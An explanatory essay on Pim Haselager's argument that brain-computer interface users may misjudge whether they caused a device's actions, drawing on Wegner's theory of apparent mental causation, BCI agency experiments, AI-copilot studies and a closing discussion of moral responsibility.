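# Pim Haselager on the sense of agency and responsibility in brain-computer interfacing

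## Brain-computer interfaces and the sense of agency

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands for a device, without using nerves or muscles. People have used BCIs to move a cursor, spell words and open and close a prosthetic hand. In "Did I Do That?", a 2013 article in *Minds and Machines*, Pim Haselager asked whether BCI users can always tell if an action was their own. He argued that they may be unsure, especially when control passes to an intelligent machine without any sign.

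Haselager trained in philosophy and psychology and is professor of the societal implications of artificial intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Much of his work combines experiments with philosophical questions about agency and responsibility. He collaborated on experiments with Rutger Vlek, a researcher at the university's Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour. A year after the article, *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency* (Vlek, van Acken et al., 2014), which Haselager co-authored, reported two laboratory pilot studies on the question.

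### From an imagined movement to a command

In an active BCI, the user deliberately controls the device by performing a mental task. (A passive BCI reads brain responses that the user does not intend as communication and may be unaware of.) The most popular task is motor imagery, in which the user imagines moving a hand while keeping it still. *The brain–computer interface cycle* (van Gerven, Farquhar and colleagues, 2009) describes what happens next as a loop.

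To move a cursor left, a user might imagine raising and lowering the left hand. Electrodes in a cap record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint electrical activity that reaches the scalp. At rest, the brain's motor areas produce steady mu and beta rhythms. Imagining a movement weakens these rhythms much as a real movement would, mostly on the opposite side of the head, so imagining a left-hand movement weakens them mainly over the right hemisphere. Software removes as much of the interference from eye blinks and muscles as it can, then reduces the signal to a few numbers, called features, such as the strength of each rhythm over the left and right motor areas. A classifier, a statistical procedure fitted to earlier recordings, uses these features to choose the more likely label, "left hand" or "right hand". The system converts the label into a command that moves the cursor.

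The user gets feedback by watching the cursor, and if it goes the wrong way, can try imagining the movement differently. Some systems also adjust their classifiers during use, so the user and the system are both learning, which can confuse a beginner. In *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, a bachelor's thesis that Haselager and Vlek helped to supervise, van Acken (2012) points out that a new user does not know whether to imagine the sight of a moving hand, the feel of it, or the effort in the muscles. When something goes wrong, the user cannot find out from the interface whether the mistake was their own or the system's.

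Brain-computer interfaces often go wrong. Bone and skin weaken the brain's signals so much that scalp electrodes detect only large numbers of neurons acting in synchrony. According to *Brain computer interfaces for communication and control* (2011), the electrodes also pick up electrical activity from power lines, the heart, the eyes and the skeletal muscles. Brain signals also differ between people, and in the same person from one session to the next.

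BCIs were slow as well. In 2009 van Gerven and colleagues reported that they usually reached at most 25 bits per minute. This rate is I(C;Y)/T, where I(C;Y) is the mutual information between the option the user meant (C) and the option the classifier picked (Y), and T is the length of a trial in minutes. With two equally likely options and a classifier that is right 90% of the time, each choice carries about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect classifier. At one choice every four seconds, the rate is about 8 bits per minute, which is very little for steering a device through a doorway.

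Engineers had good reason to put some intelligence into the device. Van Gerven and colleagues noted that some errors are more serious than others. A wheelchair that sets off when its user wants to sit still is worse than one that fails to start. A chair that can detect walls and obstacles can rule out some bad commands before anyone gets hurt. Wolpaw (2007) also argued in *Brain computer interfaces as new brain output pathways* that picking a goal demands less of the user than controlling every step towards it. It is also closer to how the healthy nervous system works, since the cortex does not manage every detail of a movement either.

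Haselager uses the term "intelligent device" for a machine that can sense its surroundings, avoid obstacles or plan a path by itself. Such a device can correct a user's poor commands, but the better it does this, the harder it is to tell from its movement what the user's brain activity contributed.

### Feeling and judging that one acts

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher defined the sense of agency in 2000 as the sense that I am the one causing or generating an action. He distinguished it from the sense that something is happening to me. A woman who is pushed over knows that her own body is falling, but she has no sense of having caused the fall.

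In 2008 Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen divided the sense of agency into a feeling and a judgment. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, calls it a "background buzz of control". The judgment of agency is the reflective, reportable conclusion that I did or did not do something, and it draws on beliefs and the situation. The judgment can occur without the feeling, as when someone alone in a room makes a movement that has a completely unexpected effect, but concludes that she must have caused it because nobody else is there.

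The leading account of the sense of agency is the comparator model, which goes back to the neuropsychologist Chris Frith. When a person reaches for a light switch, the brain sends a motor command to the arm and uses a copy of it, the efference copy, to predict how the movement will look and feel. Feedback then arrives from the eyes, skin and joints. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, describes the comparison as a subtraction. If prediction and feedback cancel out, the person feels that the movement was hers, and if a difference remains, that feeling weakens. The model fits the fact that people cannot tickle themselves, since a touch that the brain has predicted feels weaker than the same touch from someone else.

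It cannot fully explain the sense of agency, though. Haggard asks how a result of zero, the absence of a signal, could give rise to a positive experience of doing something. He also points to evidence that people partly reconstruct their sense of agency after they act. When people press a key and a tone follows, they perceive the two as closer together in time than they were, and psychologists use this shift as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. In an experiment that Moore and Haggard published in 2008, when a tone was likely, the perceived time of the press shifted toward it even on trials without a tone, which suggests that prediction caused the shift. When a tone was less likely, the shift appeared only if the tone sounded, so a later event had changed how people experienced an earlier act. Moore concludes that the brain combines several kinds of cue, and suggests that the most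 reliable one at the time dominates.

A BCI user lacks most of the bodily cues, because no limb moves and so the joints and skin provide no feedback about movement. It is unclear whether the brain makes its usual prediction, since motor imagery engages the motor cortex in nearly the same way as movement does but sends no working command to the muscles. The user is therefore left mainly with visual feedback. *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* reports the finding in its title from an experiment with people who had reasonable control over a working system. On Moore's view, context and prior belief should count for more than usual in this situation, which helps explain why Vlek and colleagues chose to study the judgment of agency.

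### Three conditions for "I did that"

The best-known theory of that judgment comes from the psychologists Wegner and Wheatley, who proposed in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that people infer their own agency much as they infer that one billiard ball has moved another. People take a thought to be the cause of an action when the thought comes shortly before the action (priority), it fits the action (consistency), and no other cause is apparent (exclusivity).

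A man might reach for a door and barely touch it just as someone on the other side pulls it open. He would still believe that he opened it, because he had thought of opening it a moment earlier, the door did what he had in mind, and he saw nobody else. He would not believe this if the door had opened before he thought of opening it, if a window had opened instead, or if he had seen the other person through a glass pane.

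Wegner and Wheatley could only estimate how closely the thought must precede the action. One estimate was three seconds, roughly the time before the mind moves on to something else. The longest was thirty seconds, the limit of short-term memory without rehearsal.

They tested priority with 51 students. Each student sat across a table from a confederate posing as another participant. The two rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty toys, stopping roughly every half minute. The student heard the names of toys, such as "swan", through headphones. The confederate heard secret instructions and, on four trials, forced the cursor to stop on the toy named in the student's headphones. After each stop, the student rated how far he or she had intended it. Students who had heard the word just before a forced stop could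 come to believe that they had intended the stop. Because their own fingers were also on the board, this was a mistake about a shared movement, which is a smaller error than claiming an event they had no part in. Someone who shares control with an intelligent device is in a similar position.

A BCI makes all three conditions somewhat harder to meet. The system needs some EEG before it can classify anything, so the response comes late. Van Acken compares this to steering a motorboat, where the delay stops being a problem with practice. Consistency is harder, because an imagined hand movement may have no natural connection with what the device does. Wegner and Wheatley note that a dowser's small wrist movements make the forked stick dip, but look so unlike the dip that the dowser loses track of the connection and concludes that the stick moved by itself. An untrained BCI user could disown a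 cursor's movement for the same reason. As for exclusivity, van Acken lists faulty measurement, bad wiring and badly written software among the other possible causes of what a BCI does. An intelligent device adds another cause, which the user may not notice.

### Two ways of being wrong

Wegner distinguished two kinds of error. In one, the illusion of control, a person believes he is doing something he is not causing. Wegner took the term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Moore gives the example of buttons at pedestrian crossings in New York. Most of them have no effect because timers run the lights, yet people press them and feel that they have done something.

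The opposite error is automatism, where a person causes an action without any sense of doing it. Victorian table-turners sat with their hands on a table, waited for spirits to move it, and sincerely believed they were not pushing it. Michael Faraday placed force gauges between their hands and the table and found that they were. Haggard describes these two errors as false positives and false negatives.

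With a BCI, the first error would be to believe that one had made a movement that the device's software produced. The second would be to control the device with one's brain activity without knowing it.

### What Haselager needs from Wegner

Wegner drew a much broader conclusion from such cases, that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, and that the experience of will is only an interpretation of the two, never a direct perception of one causing the other. This view met considerable resistance. Van Acken recounts the philosopher Glenn Carruthers's objection that young children have an intact sense of agency although they cannot yet infer that their mental states cause their actions. If so, a sense of agency cannot require that inference.

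Another objection in the thesis comes from Holly Andersen, who disputed Wegner's argument that will is not a cause because it is a feeling and causes are events. The argument works only if feelings are not events, but if a feeling has a physical basis in the brain, it is a neural event and can cause things. Andersen also rejected the idea that having separate brain pathways for acting and for feeling that one acts would make either of them illusory. Vision has separate pathways for guiding movements and for recognizing objects, and people don't conclude from this that either pathway does nothing.

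Nahmias (2002) raised a worry more directly about responsibility. Wegner wanted the experience of will to keep an important place in moral life. Nahmias thought this conflicted with Wegner's theory, because people who accepted the theory would have trouble seeing themselves as free and responsible at all.

Haselager doesn't need to take a side in this dispute, because his argument requires only that a person's judgment of agency can be wrong in a particular case. The examples of the dead buttons and the turning tables are enough to show this, and neither Carruthers nor Andersen denies it. The cases of the children show at most that a sense of agency can also arise in other ways, and a feeling of will that sometimes causes actions can still mislead on other occasions.

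The stronger thesis would not help Haselager much. According to the 2014 chapter, whether a user did something depends on whether the user's brain states caused it. That question has a definite answer for each movement of a wheelchair or cursor, whatever the truth about conscious will, and a user's report can be right or wrong about it.

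## A wheelchair and a cursor that act without the user noticing

In one of Haselager's examples, which Van Acken quotes in full, a man called Fred drives a 200-pound wheelchair through a BCI and hits another man, Ken, with serious consequences. The chair is an intelligent device that shares control with its user, so Fred may have wanted it to go where it went without having made it go there.

### Did Fred turn the chair?

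Suppose Fred wants to go left through a doorway. He imagines moving his left hand, and the chair turns left and runs into Ken. Haselager's description allows for three sequences of events:

- Fred performed the mental task properly, the decoder read "left", and the chair obeyed.
- Fred tried, but his attempt did not produce the brain activity that the decoder needed. The chair's software detected the doorway, assumed that he wanted to go through it, and made the turn.
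- Fred produced the right brain activity, but the decoder misread it. The chair's software made the turn anyway.

Fred cannot tell whether the chair turned left because of his brain states or because of its own software. In each case he wants the same thing, makes what feels like the same effort and sees the same turn, and he can judge his attempts only by what the chair does. The test in the 2014 chapter is whether the user's brain states caused the movement. If they did, Fred turned the chair. If the software determined the turn, he was like a child in the back of a car who turns a toy steering wheel left just as the driver does. Haselager therefore says that Fred "may not have done it" even when he is going where he wanted to go.

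To extend the example, suppose the decoder correctly reads Fred's command to turn left, but the chair overrides it because a sensor registers a shadow as a wall. The chair goes straight ahead and hits Ken. Fred knows something went wrong, but not what, and he will probably blame the decoder or his own concentration. If he is still learning, he may abandon a way of imagining the movement that had worked.

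According to Haselager, such cases are so confusing because control switches implicitly. The chair takes over based on its own interpretation of the situation, or on background assumptions about what Fred generally wants, and Fred gets no signal when this happens. If a lamp came on at every takeover, he would still lose control of some turns, but he would know which ones.

A useful lamp might be hard to design, though. Van Acken compares a user who has to follow a constant analysis of errors to a pilot who concentrates on the gauges instead of on flying the plane. Under shared control there may also be no clear moment of takeover to signal, because the user and the machine both influence the movement and only how much each contributes changes.

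When the wheelchair's software helps Fred without his noticing, all three of Wegner and Wheatley's conditions seem to be met. Fred thought of turning left just before the chair turned, the turn matched his thought, and he noticed no other cause. He would therefore probably feel that he made the turn even if the software made it, which would be an illusion of control. Better software makes this mistake more likely, because the chair less often goes somewhere Fred had not thought of, and so he has less reason to wonder whether he is steering.

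Haselager himself predicted only that users would be uncertain, after successes as well as failures. This fits a user who knows that the chair can take over but not when it does. In *Can BCIs Enlighten the Concept of Agency?* (2021), Haselager, Mecacci and Wolkenstein describe the behavior of such a system as the combined work of three intelligences: the human, the BCI and the device. They expect this to cause more confusion about agency, though they call the earlier discussion of these devices speculative.

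### Giving the credit away

If Fred knows that the chair is intelligent, he may make the opposite mistake and think he didn't cause a turn that he did command. The software is an obvious alternative explanation for anything the chair does, which weakens exclusivity.

Van Acken also argues that a user may come to see an adaptive BCI as a partner in the action rather than a tool, because it can respond differently to the same brain activity as its settings change. People see a hammer as a tool because it drives in nails reliably, and they would stop seeing it that way if it shook at random.

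Facilitated communication, a discredited technique for people whose disabilities prevent them from speaking, provides some evidence that people can attribute their own actions to someone else. A facilitator steadied the client's hand at a keyboard, and clients who had never said a word seemed to type long reports. In one test, researchers played different questions to the facilitator and client through headphones, and the typed answers matched the questions the facilitator heard. The facilitators were writing the messages, apparently without realizing it.

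Haselager cites *Clever Hands* (2003), in which Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow reproduced this mistake in the laboratory. Each of 19 students rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a partner laid two fingers on top of the student's. The experimenter told the students to sense the partner's answers from tiny muscle movements and press the key the partner wanted, rather than answer for themselves. The partner was a confederate whose headphones played no questions.

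The students still got 87% of easy questions such as whether a year has fifteen months right, and that knowledge can only have been their own. But when the experimenter asked who had influenced the answers, they gave the partner about 36% of the credit on average, and nobody gave the correct figure of zero.

In another experiment, with 66 students, some watched a video that presented the technique as a success and others watched one that debunked it. The first group gave the partner 41% of the credit and the second group 24%. The videos had no effect on how many questions the students got right, but those who had seen the favorable video were more inclined to report feeling a pulse from the partner's finger just before they pressed a key.

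Wegner and colleagues attribute the results to a loss of exclusivity. The students may well have thought of the right answer before pressing the key, but they also saw the partner as a possible cause, and this was enough to weaken their sense of having produced the answer themselves. If the same holds for wheelchairs, a salesman's praise of the chair's software could change which turns Fred regards as his own without changing how he drives.

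The effect would probably be smaller in a wheelchair. The students were told to look for someone else's influence, while Fred sets out to steer. The true answer was also at the end of the scale, so any error had to give the partner too much credit. Even so, 13 of the 19 students in the first of these experiments gave themselves more than half of the credit.

### An AI copilot

Engineers have built many devices of the kind Haselager had in mind. Of the papers surveyed in *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (2022), 18 (27%) explicitly discussed shared control, mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and semi-autonomous navigation. In many of the other systems, the user gave a general command to an exoskeleton or a robotic arm, which then used its own sensors to carry it out.

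A more recent example is *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, which Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles published in September 2025. Four people, one of them paralyzed from the waist down, wore EEG caps and controlled a cursor or a robotic arm. For the arm, the researchers put four blocks on a table and four crosses where the blocks should go. A decoder translated the participant's brain activity into arm movements, while an AI copilot located the blocks and crosses in a camera image.

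The copilot inferred the participant's goal largely from where the arm went. When the arm came within 2.54 cm of a block or a free cross, it automatically picked up or put down a block. An earlier version also scored each possible goal on its distance from the arm combined with the angle between the decoded movement and the goal's direction. The arm acted only on the goal with the highest score.

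The copilot helped all four participants. The paralyzed man moved a single block to its cross in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. The other three together improved from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63 in 80. In the harder task of moving all four blocks, the paralyzed man took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) reports that his control of the cursor improved fourfold.

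These gains may not extend to everyone. The team also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day, but the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough for them to continue.

It is hard to say who moved the blocks. The man never succeeded without the copilot, but the blocks stood 12 to 14 cm apart, so he had to bring the arm close to the right one before the copilot could grasp it. By the test in the 2014 chapter, his brain states caused part of what happened, so the question "Did I do that?" still has a definite answer, "partly".

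The study also includes a case similar to the chair that overrides a correct command. In one of the paralyzed man's early trials, the scoring rule kept the arm from picking up the next block in the sequence, and about five seconds later the arm picked up a wrong one. Anyone who saw only the result would have thought the man had made a mistake.

He could at least see the arm start to grasp by itself. Software that gently steers a cursor toward a target may give no such sign, which makes it closer to the implicit switching that worries Haselager.

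### A cursor that learns from its user's reactions

With a passive BCI, people can steer a device without trying to, unlike Fred and the participants at UCLA, who were trying to control something.

Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, had participants watch a cursor jump from point to point on a four-by-four grid. One corner was the target. At first the cursor moved at random, in one of up to eight directions. Each jump evoked a brief EEG response, and its size depended on how far the jump deviated from the direction of the target. This difference was visible after about 180 milliseconds and came mainly from the medial prefrontal cortex. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the brain was comparing the jump with what it had predicted.

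They first trained a classifier on the two extremes, jumps straight toward the target and jumps at least 135 degrees off course, and then used its output to adjust the cursor. If a jump to the northeast evoked a "wrong" response, the software made that direction less likely in future, while a "right" response made it more likely. Over a series of jumps, the probabilities came to favor the correct corner, though no single response revealed it. Innovations Report's *Brain-Computer Interface* compares this to the party game in which children guide a player by calling "hot" or "cold", except that the participants did not know they were giving hints.

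On the small grid, a cursor moving at random took 27 jumps on average to reach the target. The participants' responses reduced this to 13, and perfect feedback would have reduced it to 10. The system therefore saved 14 of a possible 17 jumps, or 82%. On a six-by-six grid, which the researchers had not used for training, the average fell from 90 jumps to 23, and the best possible figure was 14.

The participants influenced the cursor without being aware of it, which makes this a case of automatism. Fred made the opposite error in the doorway, where he thought he had an influence that he did not have.

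Haselager and colleagues ask whether people would experience such a movement as something like a wink, a blink, or an event in which they had no part. A wink is intentional, and the participants did want the cursor to reach the corner, but they did nothing to bring this about. A blink can be an involuntary response to something outside the person, like the responses that the system used, but a person who blinks moves her own eyelid and can usually notice it. The idea that the participants had no part in the movement fits their experience best, although it fits the causal facts worst, because the cursor would have kept wandering without their responses.

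Haselager and colleagues accept that in one sense the movements are the user's actions, since the user's brain states are part of the chain of causes. They doubt whether this is enough to make the user a genuine agent, but say they have no answer. They make no claim about how common such confusions are, and allow that these may be highly exceptional in practice. They use the technology for what they call "empirically guided thought experiments", and compare it to the Large Hadron Collider, which creates extreme conditions so that physicists can observe what is normally hidden.

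Haselager and colleagues' most interesting suggestion is that a passive BCI might create intentions where it seems only to detect them. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "multiple drafts" model, in which the brain processes many streams of information in parallel and most of them vanish without affecting what a person does, says or remembers. A passive BCI can pick up one of these streams early and turn it into an action. They compare this to eavesdropping on a government planning office that is working on several plans and may adopt none of them. If someone acts on an overheard fragment, it has consequences it might never have had otherwise.

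The suggestion applies only weakly to the experiment that Zander and colleagues ran. Their participants had a fixed target, so the system had no need to create a preference for one corner. The system inferred that preference indirectly from detecting that some jumps were unexpected, which was possible because the task gave participants only one goal.

Haselager and colleagues therefore alter the case so that the user chooses a corner herself and can change her mind during the game. A passing reaction to one jump could then send the cursor toward a corner she had not settled on, and she would learn what she supposedly wanted only by watching where it went. People often work out their motives after acting, but here the cursor's movement would reflect a machine's estimate of what she wanted, which she might accept as her own choice.

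## Experiments on control that users only believe they have

In 2012 two bachelor's students at Radboud University, Jan-Philip van Acken and Evine Beursken, tested whether people would claim to have made movements through a BCI that only appeared to give them control. They drew on two earlier experiments, one with a mirror and one with a fake BCI. Their projects became the two pilot studies in the 2014 chapter.

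### A stranger's hands and a fake interface

Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman published the mirror experiment, known as "helping hands", in 2004. A participant kept her arms still and watched herself in a mirror. A helper hid behind her and stretched his arms forward, so that his hands appeared where hers should have been. He heard instructions for hand movements through headphones, while the participant heard either the same instructions or nothing. She then rated from 1 to 7 how much she had felt that she controlled the arms and that she was consciously willing them to move. The two ratings averaged 3.00 when participants heard the instructions and 2.05 when they did not.

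The participants knew that the hands belonged to someone else, and 3 is a low score on a scale where 1 means no control. Hearing what was about to happen still raised the score, as Wegner and Wheatley's conditions of priority and consistency would predict. The comparator model explains this result less easily because, as van Acken points out, the participants kept still, so their brains had sent no motor command from which to predict what they would see.

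In 2010 Lynn, Berger, Riddle and Morsella did a similar experiment with a machine in place of the helper. They asked people to move a line on a screen as often as possible by intending it to move. The participants believed that a BCI was picking up their intentions, but they were watching a pre-made animation. They still reported that they had deliberately moved the line.

Van Acken objects that Lynn and colleagues apparently recorded no brain activity, so they could not check whether people were still trying to move the line or had given up. Lynn and colleagues also measured the sense of agency only indirectly. He therefore combined a fake BCI with a real EEG recording and the two questions from "helping hands".

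### Two pilot studies in Nijmegen

Van Acken told six students that they would control a virtual hand through an EEG cap. They were to imagine moving their left hand up and down when they heard "thumbs up", and their right hand when they heard "okay". The virtual hand would then make the gesture named. In reality, the computer played short films. Each session had 60 trials, and the gesture matched the instruction in 54 of them. The other six showed the wrong gesture, to imitate a good BCI that is right 90% of the time.

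The students' average rating was 5.00 in the session where the virtual hand moved 2.5 seconds after the instruction, and 4.33 in the session where it moved after 5.5 seconds. Four of the six said afterwards that they had believed they were in control. A fifth had slight doubts, because the hand had performed just as well when the student was nearly dozing off. The sixth claimed to have seen through the trick midway into the first session, though van Acken suspected the student said this only to avoid looking foolish.

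The effect of the delay depends heavily on the student who claimed to have seen through the trick, who gave a rating of 5 with the short delay and 3 with the long one. Three of the others gave the same rating both times, and two gave a rating one point lower with the long delay. Without the student who made that claim, the averages would be 5.0 for the short delay and 4.6 for the long one.

When the hand made the wrong gesture, some students thought the mistake was theirs. Van Acken takes this as a sign that they saw the BCI as a tool and themselves as the only agent, which would satisfy the condition of exclusivity. He adds that nobody felt the system's reading of the EEG improve over time. But his results show that three of the six answered the question about this with a 5 out of 7 in one of their sessions, so some may have thought the machine was learning too.

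Beursken's pilot tested whether people feel more control when the imagined movement resembles what the device does. Eight students each tried two versions with a pair of virtual hands. In the natural version, imagining the left hand moving up and down seemed to make the left virtual hand do the same. In the arbitrary version, it seemed to make both virtual hands give a thumbs up. The average ratings were 4.19 for the natural version and 3.69 for the arbitrary one, and the difference was not significant. The test statistic and p-value printed in the chapter are incompatible, so only the averages are usable.

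Van Acken's students gave higher ratings than Beursken's, even though his version was arbitrary too. Vlek and colleagues suspect this had to do with the preparations, during which van Acken's students, unlike Beursken's, saw their live EEG on a screen and watched it change as they blinked and clenched their teeth. If this explains the difference, a demonstration that the electrodes work can make people feel more control over a device that the electrodes do not steer. But van Acken's students could look up the instructions during the task and saw one virtual hand instead of two, so the pilots cannot show which difference mattered.

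### How much the pilots prove

Vlek and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for such small groups, but they point out that the ratings in both pilots were higher than in "helping hands". This comparison between different studies shows little, because Wegner's participants knew that someone else was moving the hands, while an experimenter had told the students in Nijmegen that they would be in control. Van Acken originally supported the comparison with t-tests in a thesis, then withdrew them in the revised version because the data did not meet the tests' assumptions, although the revised abstract still calls the difference significant. The chapter also describes the ratings in both pilots as above the midpoint of the scale, but the midpoint between 1 and 7 is 4, and the ratings in Beursken's arbitrary version were not above it.

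A more serious problem is that neither pilot had a condition with a working BCI, so we don't know what ratings people would give if they really controlled the virtual hand. If they also gave a 5, the ratings would not distinguish real control from imaginary control, and Haselager would have strong evidence for his worry. If they gave a 6.5, people could tell the difference at least to some extent.

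The pilots do show that such a mistake can happen. After 120 trials, four students still believed they had been moving a virtual hand, although their brain activity had no effect on it. However, the students never had control, so they could not lose it to a machine without noticing. The virtual hand was also not an intelligent device. The pilots looked only for the illusion of control, and they could not have detected automatism because the students' brain activity never moved the hand. They therefore do not test Haselager's argument about the wheelchair.

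### When the interface works

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Nathan Evans and colleagues at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne used a real BCI. Fifteen people learned to move a cursor to the left or right edge of a screen by imagining that they were clasping their left or right hand. To join the main experiment, they had to get the decoder to pick the correct direction more than 75% of the time and say that they felt able to steer. They took a little over three seconds to reach the edge. In 10,000 simulated runs, a cursor moving at random never got there within the six seconds allowed.

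The researchers then delayed the cursor's response to the decoded brain activity by up to 3.75 seconds. For eight of the participants, they also reversed the cursor's direction on some trials, so that it went right when the decoder read "left". After each trial, participants reported, yes or no, whether they had felt in control.

People generally felt less control when the cursor departed from what the decoder had read. But when they were steering badly and the distortion corrected the cursor's movement, their sense of agency could be high, and it could even increase with the size of the distortion. For example, if a participant was trying to go left and the decoder read "right", the cursor still went left if the researchers had reversed it on that trial.

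This is closer to the wheelchair case than either of the Radboud pilots is. The reversal helped only by accident, but for the participant it had the same effect as software that silently corrects a bad command. The cursor went where the participant wanted, and the participant felt in control of it. However, the participant's brain activity still drove the reversed cursor, whereas the wheelchair's software may make the turn without any contribution from the user's brain.

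These participants had no paralysis. *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* describes a related experiment with a tetraplegic person who used a BCI with electrodes inside the brain. The researchers varied how well the sensory feedback matched the decoded commands. They found evidence that the primary motor cortex processes both these mismatches and the user's subjective experience of the action. The experiment cannot show how common such experiences are because it had only one participant.

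Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, doubt that the sense of agency over a BCI is illusory. Their participants imagined moving their right hand to make a robotic hand press a key, which was soon followed by a tone. The participants then estimated the time between the press and the tone, and rated how far the robotic hand had moved according to their own will. Shorter time estimates suggest a stronger sense of agency.

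In a first study, with 27 people, the time estimates were on average no longer for the robotic hand than for the participant's own finger. But at the shortest delay people estimated 210 milliseconds for their own finger and 290 for the robotic one, while at the longest delay their estimates were longer for their own finger.

The main evidence against an illusion is that people whose brain activity the decoder classified more accurately also felt more in control, although nobody had told them their accuracy. A second study, with 30 new participants over two days, found the same. Accuracy in that study was only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

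But accuracy accounted for only about 19% of the variation in felt control in the first study and 9% in the second. Someone with a good decoder may also be right to feel more control in general and still be wrong about a particular key press, which is all that Haselager's argument requires. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that they left out a passive condition, in which the movement would have happened without the participant's will, because the task was already tiring. Without it, they could not see whether people would also have claimed movements that they did not cause.

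### Who broke the coffee cup?

How much responsibility people feel may also depend on the mental task a BCI requires. *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements* (Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of BCI in virtual reality. Each participant wore a headset that showed a virtual body in place of her own. For a minute the virtual arm copied her real arm's movements, so that she would come to experience the virtual body as hers. She then kept still while the virtual arm reached for one of two buttons.

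In one condition she triggered the reach by imagining an arm movement. In another she looked at the button, which flickered at its own rate. The visual cortex responds at the same rate as a flickering light, so the BCI could identify which button she was looking at. In a third condition she only watched the arm move.

Sometimes the arm knocked a vase, glass, coffee cup or pencil stand off the table and broke it. The participant then rated how responsible she felt. In one trial per condition, the object fell without the arm touching it, so the researchers could check that people were not accepting blame for everything.

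The 29 participants reported the strongest sense of agency when they imagined the movement, a weaker one when they looked at the flickering button, and the weakest when they only watched. They also felt more responsible for the broken objects when they had imagined the movement, but with the flickering button they felt no more responsible than when they only watched.

By the causal test in the 2014 chapter, this difference is hard to justify. With both BCIs, the participant's brain activity set the arm in motion, but she did not steer it into the cup, because the researchers had arranged the accident. Her sense of responsibility seems to have depended more on how she triggered the movement than on what she had caused. Nierula and colleagues suggest that people feel responsible only if the brain has made a motor plan. Consistent with this, participants with stronger activity in the sensorimotor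 areas while imagining the movement felt more responsible.

All the participants were women. The researchers excluded 11 of the 40 who completed the experiment because the BCIs had not worked accurately enough for them. People with less reliable control would have more reason to wonder whether a movement was theirs, and the results do not show how they would have felt.

### A robot that helps openly

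None of these experiments included a machine that could do part of the task by itself. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) tested one with 30 healthy adults in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*. They worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, where each participant had a mobile robot with an arm. Each pair had ten minutes to get the right food and drink onto the table for both of them. Every pair did this at three levels of autonomy.

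| Level | What the user decided | Successful attempts | Average time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | The robot's route, the objects and what to do with them | 2 of 15 | 250 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | The robot's destinations, the objects and what to do with them | 12 of 15 | 143 seconds |
| Full automation | Which meal and which drink | 10 of 15 | 17 seconds |

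At the two lower levels, users steered the robot and selected objects with their eyes, and chose between picking something up and putting it down by imagining a left- or right-hand movement. With full automation, they used only imagined movements, to choose between two drinks and two meals, so the robot depended entirely on an EEG decoder that had been right just 59% of the time in offline tests. Shared autonomy and full automation did not differ significantly in success, but both did significantly better than assisted teleoperation.

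Participants found full automation much less demanding than the other two levels, which did not differ significantly in workload. Most also preferred it. The effect on the sense of agency was much less clear. The level of autonomy had a barely significant overall effect on how far people felt in control (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The comparison closest to significance showed a tendency to feel more in control with shared autonomy than with full automation (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness did not change significantly either. According to the paper's introduction, assisted teleoperation scored significantly worse on agency, but the results section does not support this.

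These ratings changed surprisingly little when the time people spent giving commands fell from more than four minutes to 17 seconds. Douglas and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2025 study of assistive robots, in which people felt less agency as the machine did more. Perhaps choosing the meal was enough to make people feel that serving it was their own action. The questionnaire may also have been too general to detect a difference, since people filled it in once after each level and did not judge individual movements. The levels also differed in how people gave commands, so even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to autonomy alone.

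The study has only limited bearing on Haselager's claim. Participants received instructions and a practice trial for each level, so they knew what the robot would do by itself, and the level stayed the same throughout an attempt. The man in Haselager's wheelchair does not know when the software takes over. To test whether people in his position can tell which movements are theirs, researchers would need to switch a robot's help on and off without warning, record what caused each movement, and ask the user about it straight away.

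## The spilled coffee: moral and legal responsibility

At the end of their chapter, Vlek and colleagues describe an accident. Frank imagines moving his left hand so that a robot hand will pick up a cup of hot coffee for Louis. The coffee spills over Louis, damaging his clothes and slightly burning his skin. Frank performed the mental task correctly and some part of the BCI failed, but he thinks he must have performed the task badly, so he feels guilty and perhaps pays for the damage.

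Some students in the pilots had blamed themselves in the same way. One said, "I think I did something wrong a few times," although the student had been thinking of moving the left hand, as the task required, when the virtual hand made the wrong gesture.

### Cause, guilt and responsibility

Did Frank cause the spill, does he feel responsible for it, and is he responsible for it? These questions can have different answers.

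Vlek and colleagues answer no to the first question, because Frank's brain states played no causal role in the outcome. This is true only if we separate the spill from the movement that led to it. If Frank's imagined movement sent the robot hand toward the cup, his brain activity is part of the history of the accident, just as a driver whose brakes fail has still set the car in motion. Frank would have had no part in it only if the robot hand had moved by itself.

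Frank certainly feels responsible. Vlek and colleagues suspect that inconspicuous features of the situation can strongly influence this feeling. If the live EEG display did make van Acken's students feel more in control, seeing his brain waves while a technician fits the cap might also make Frank feel guiltier about a spill an hour later, although seeing them has no bearing on who caused the spill.

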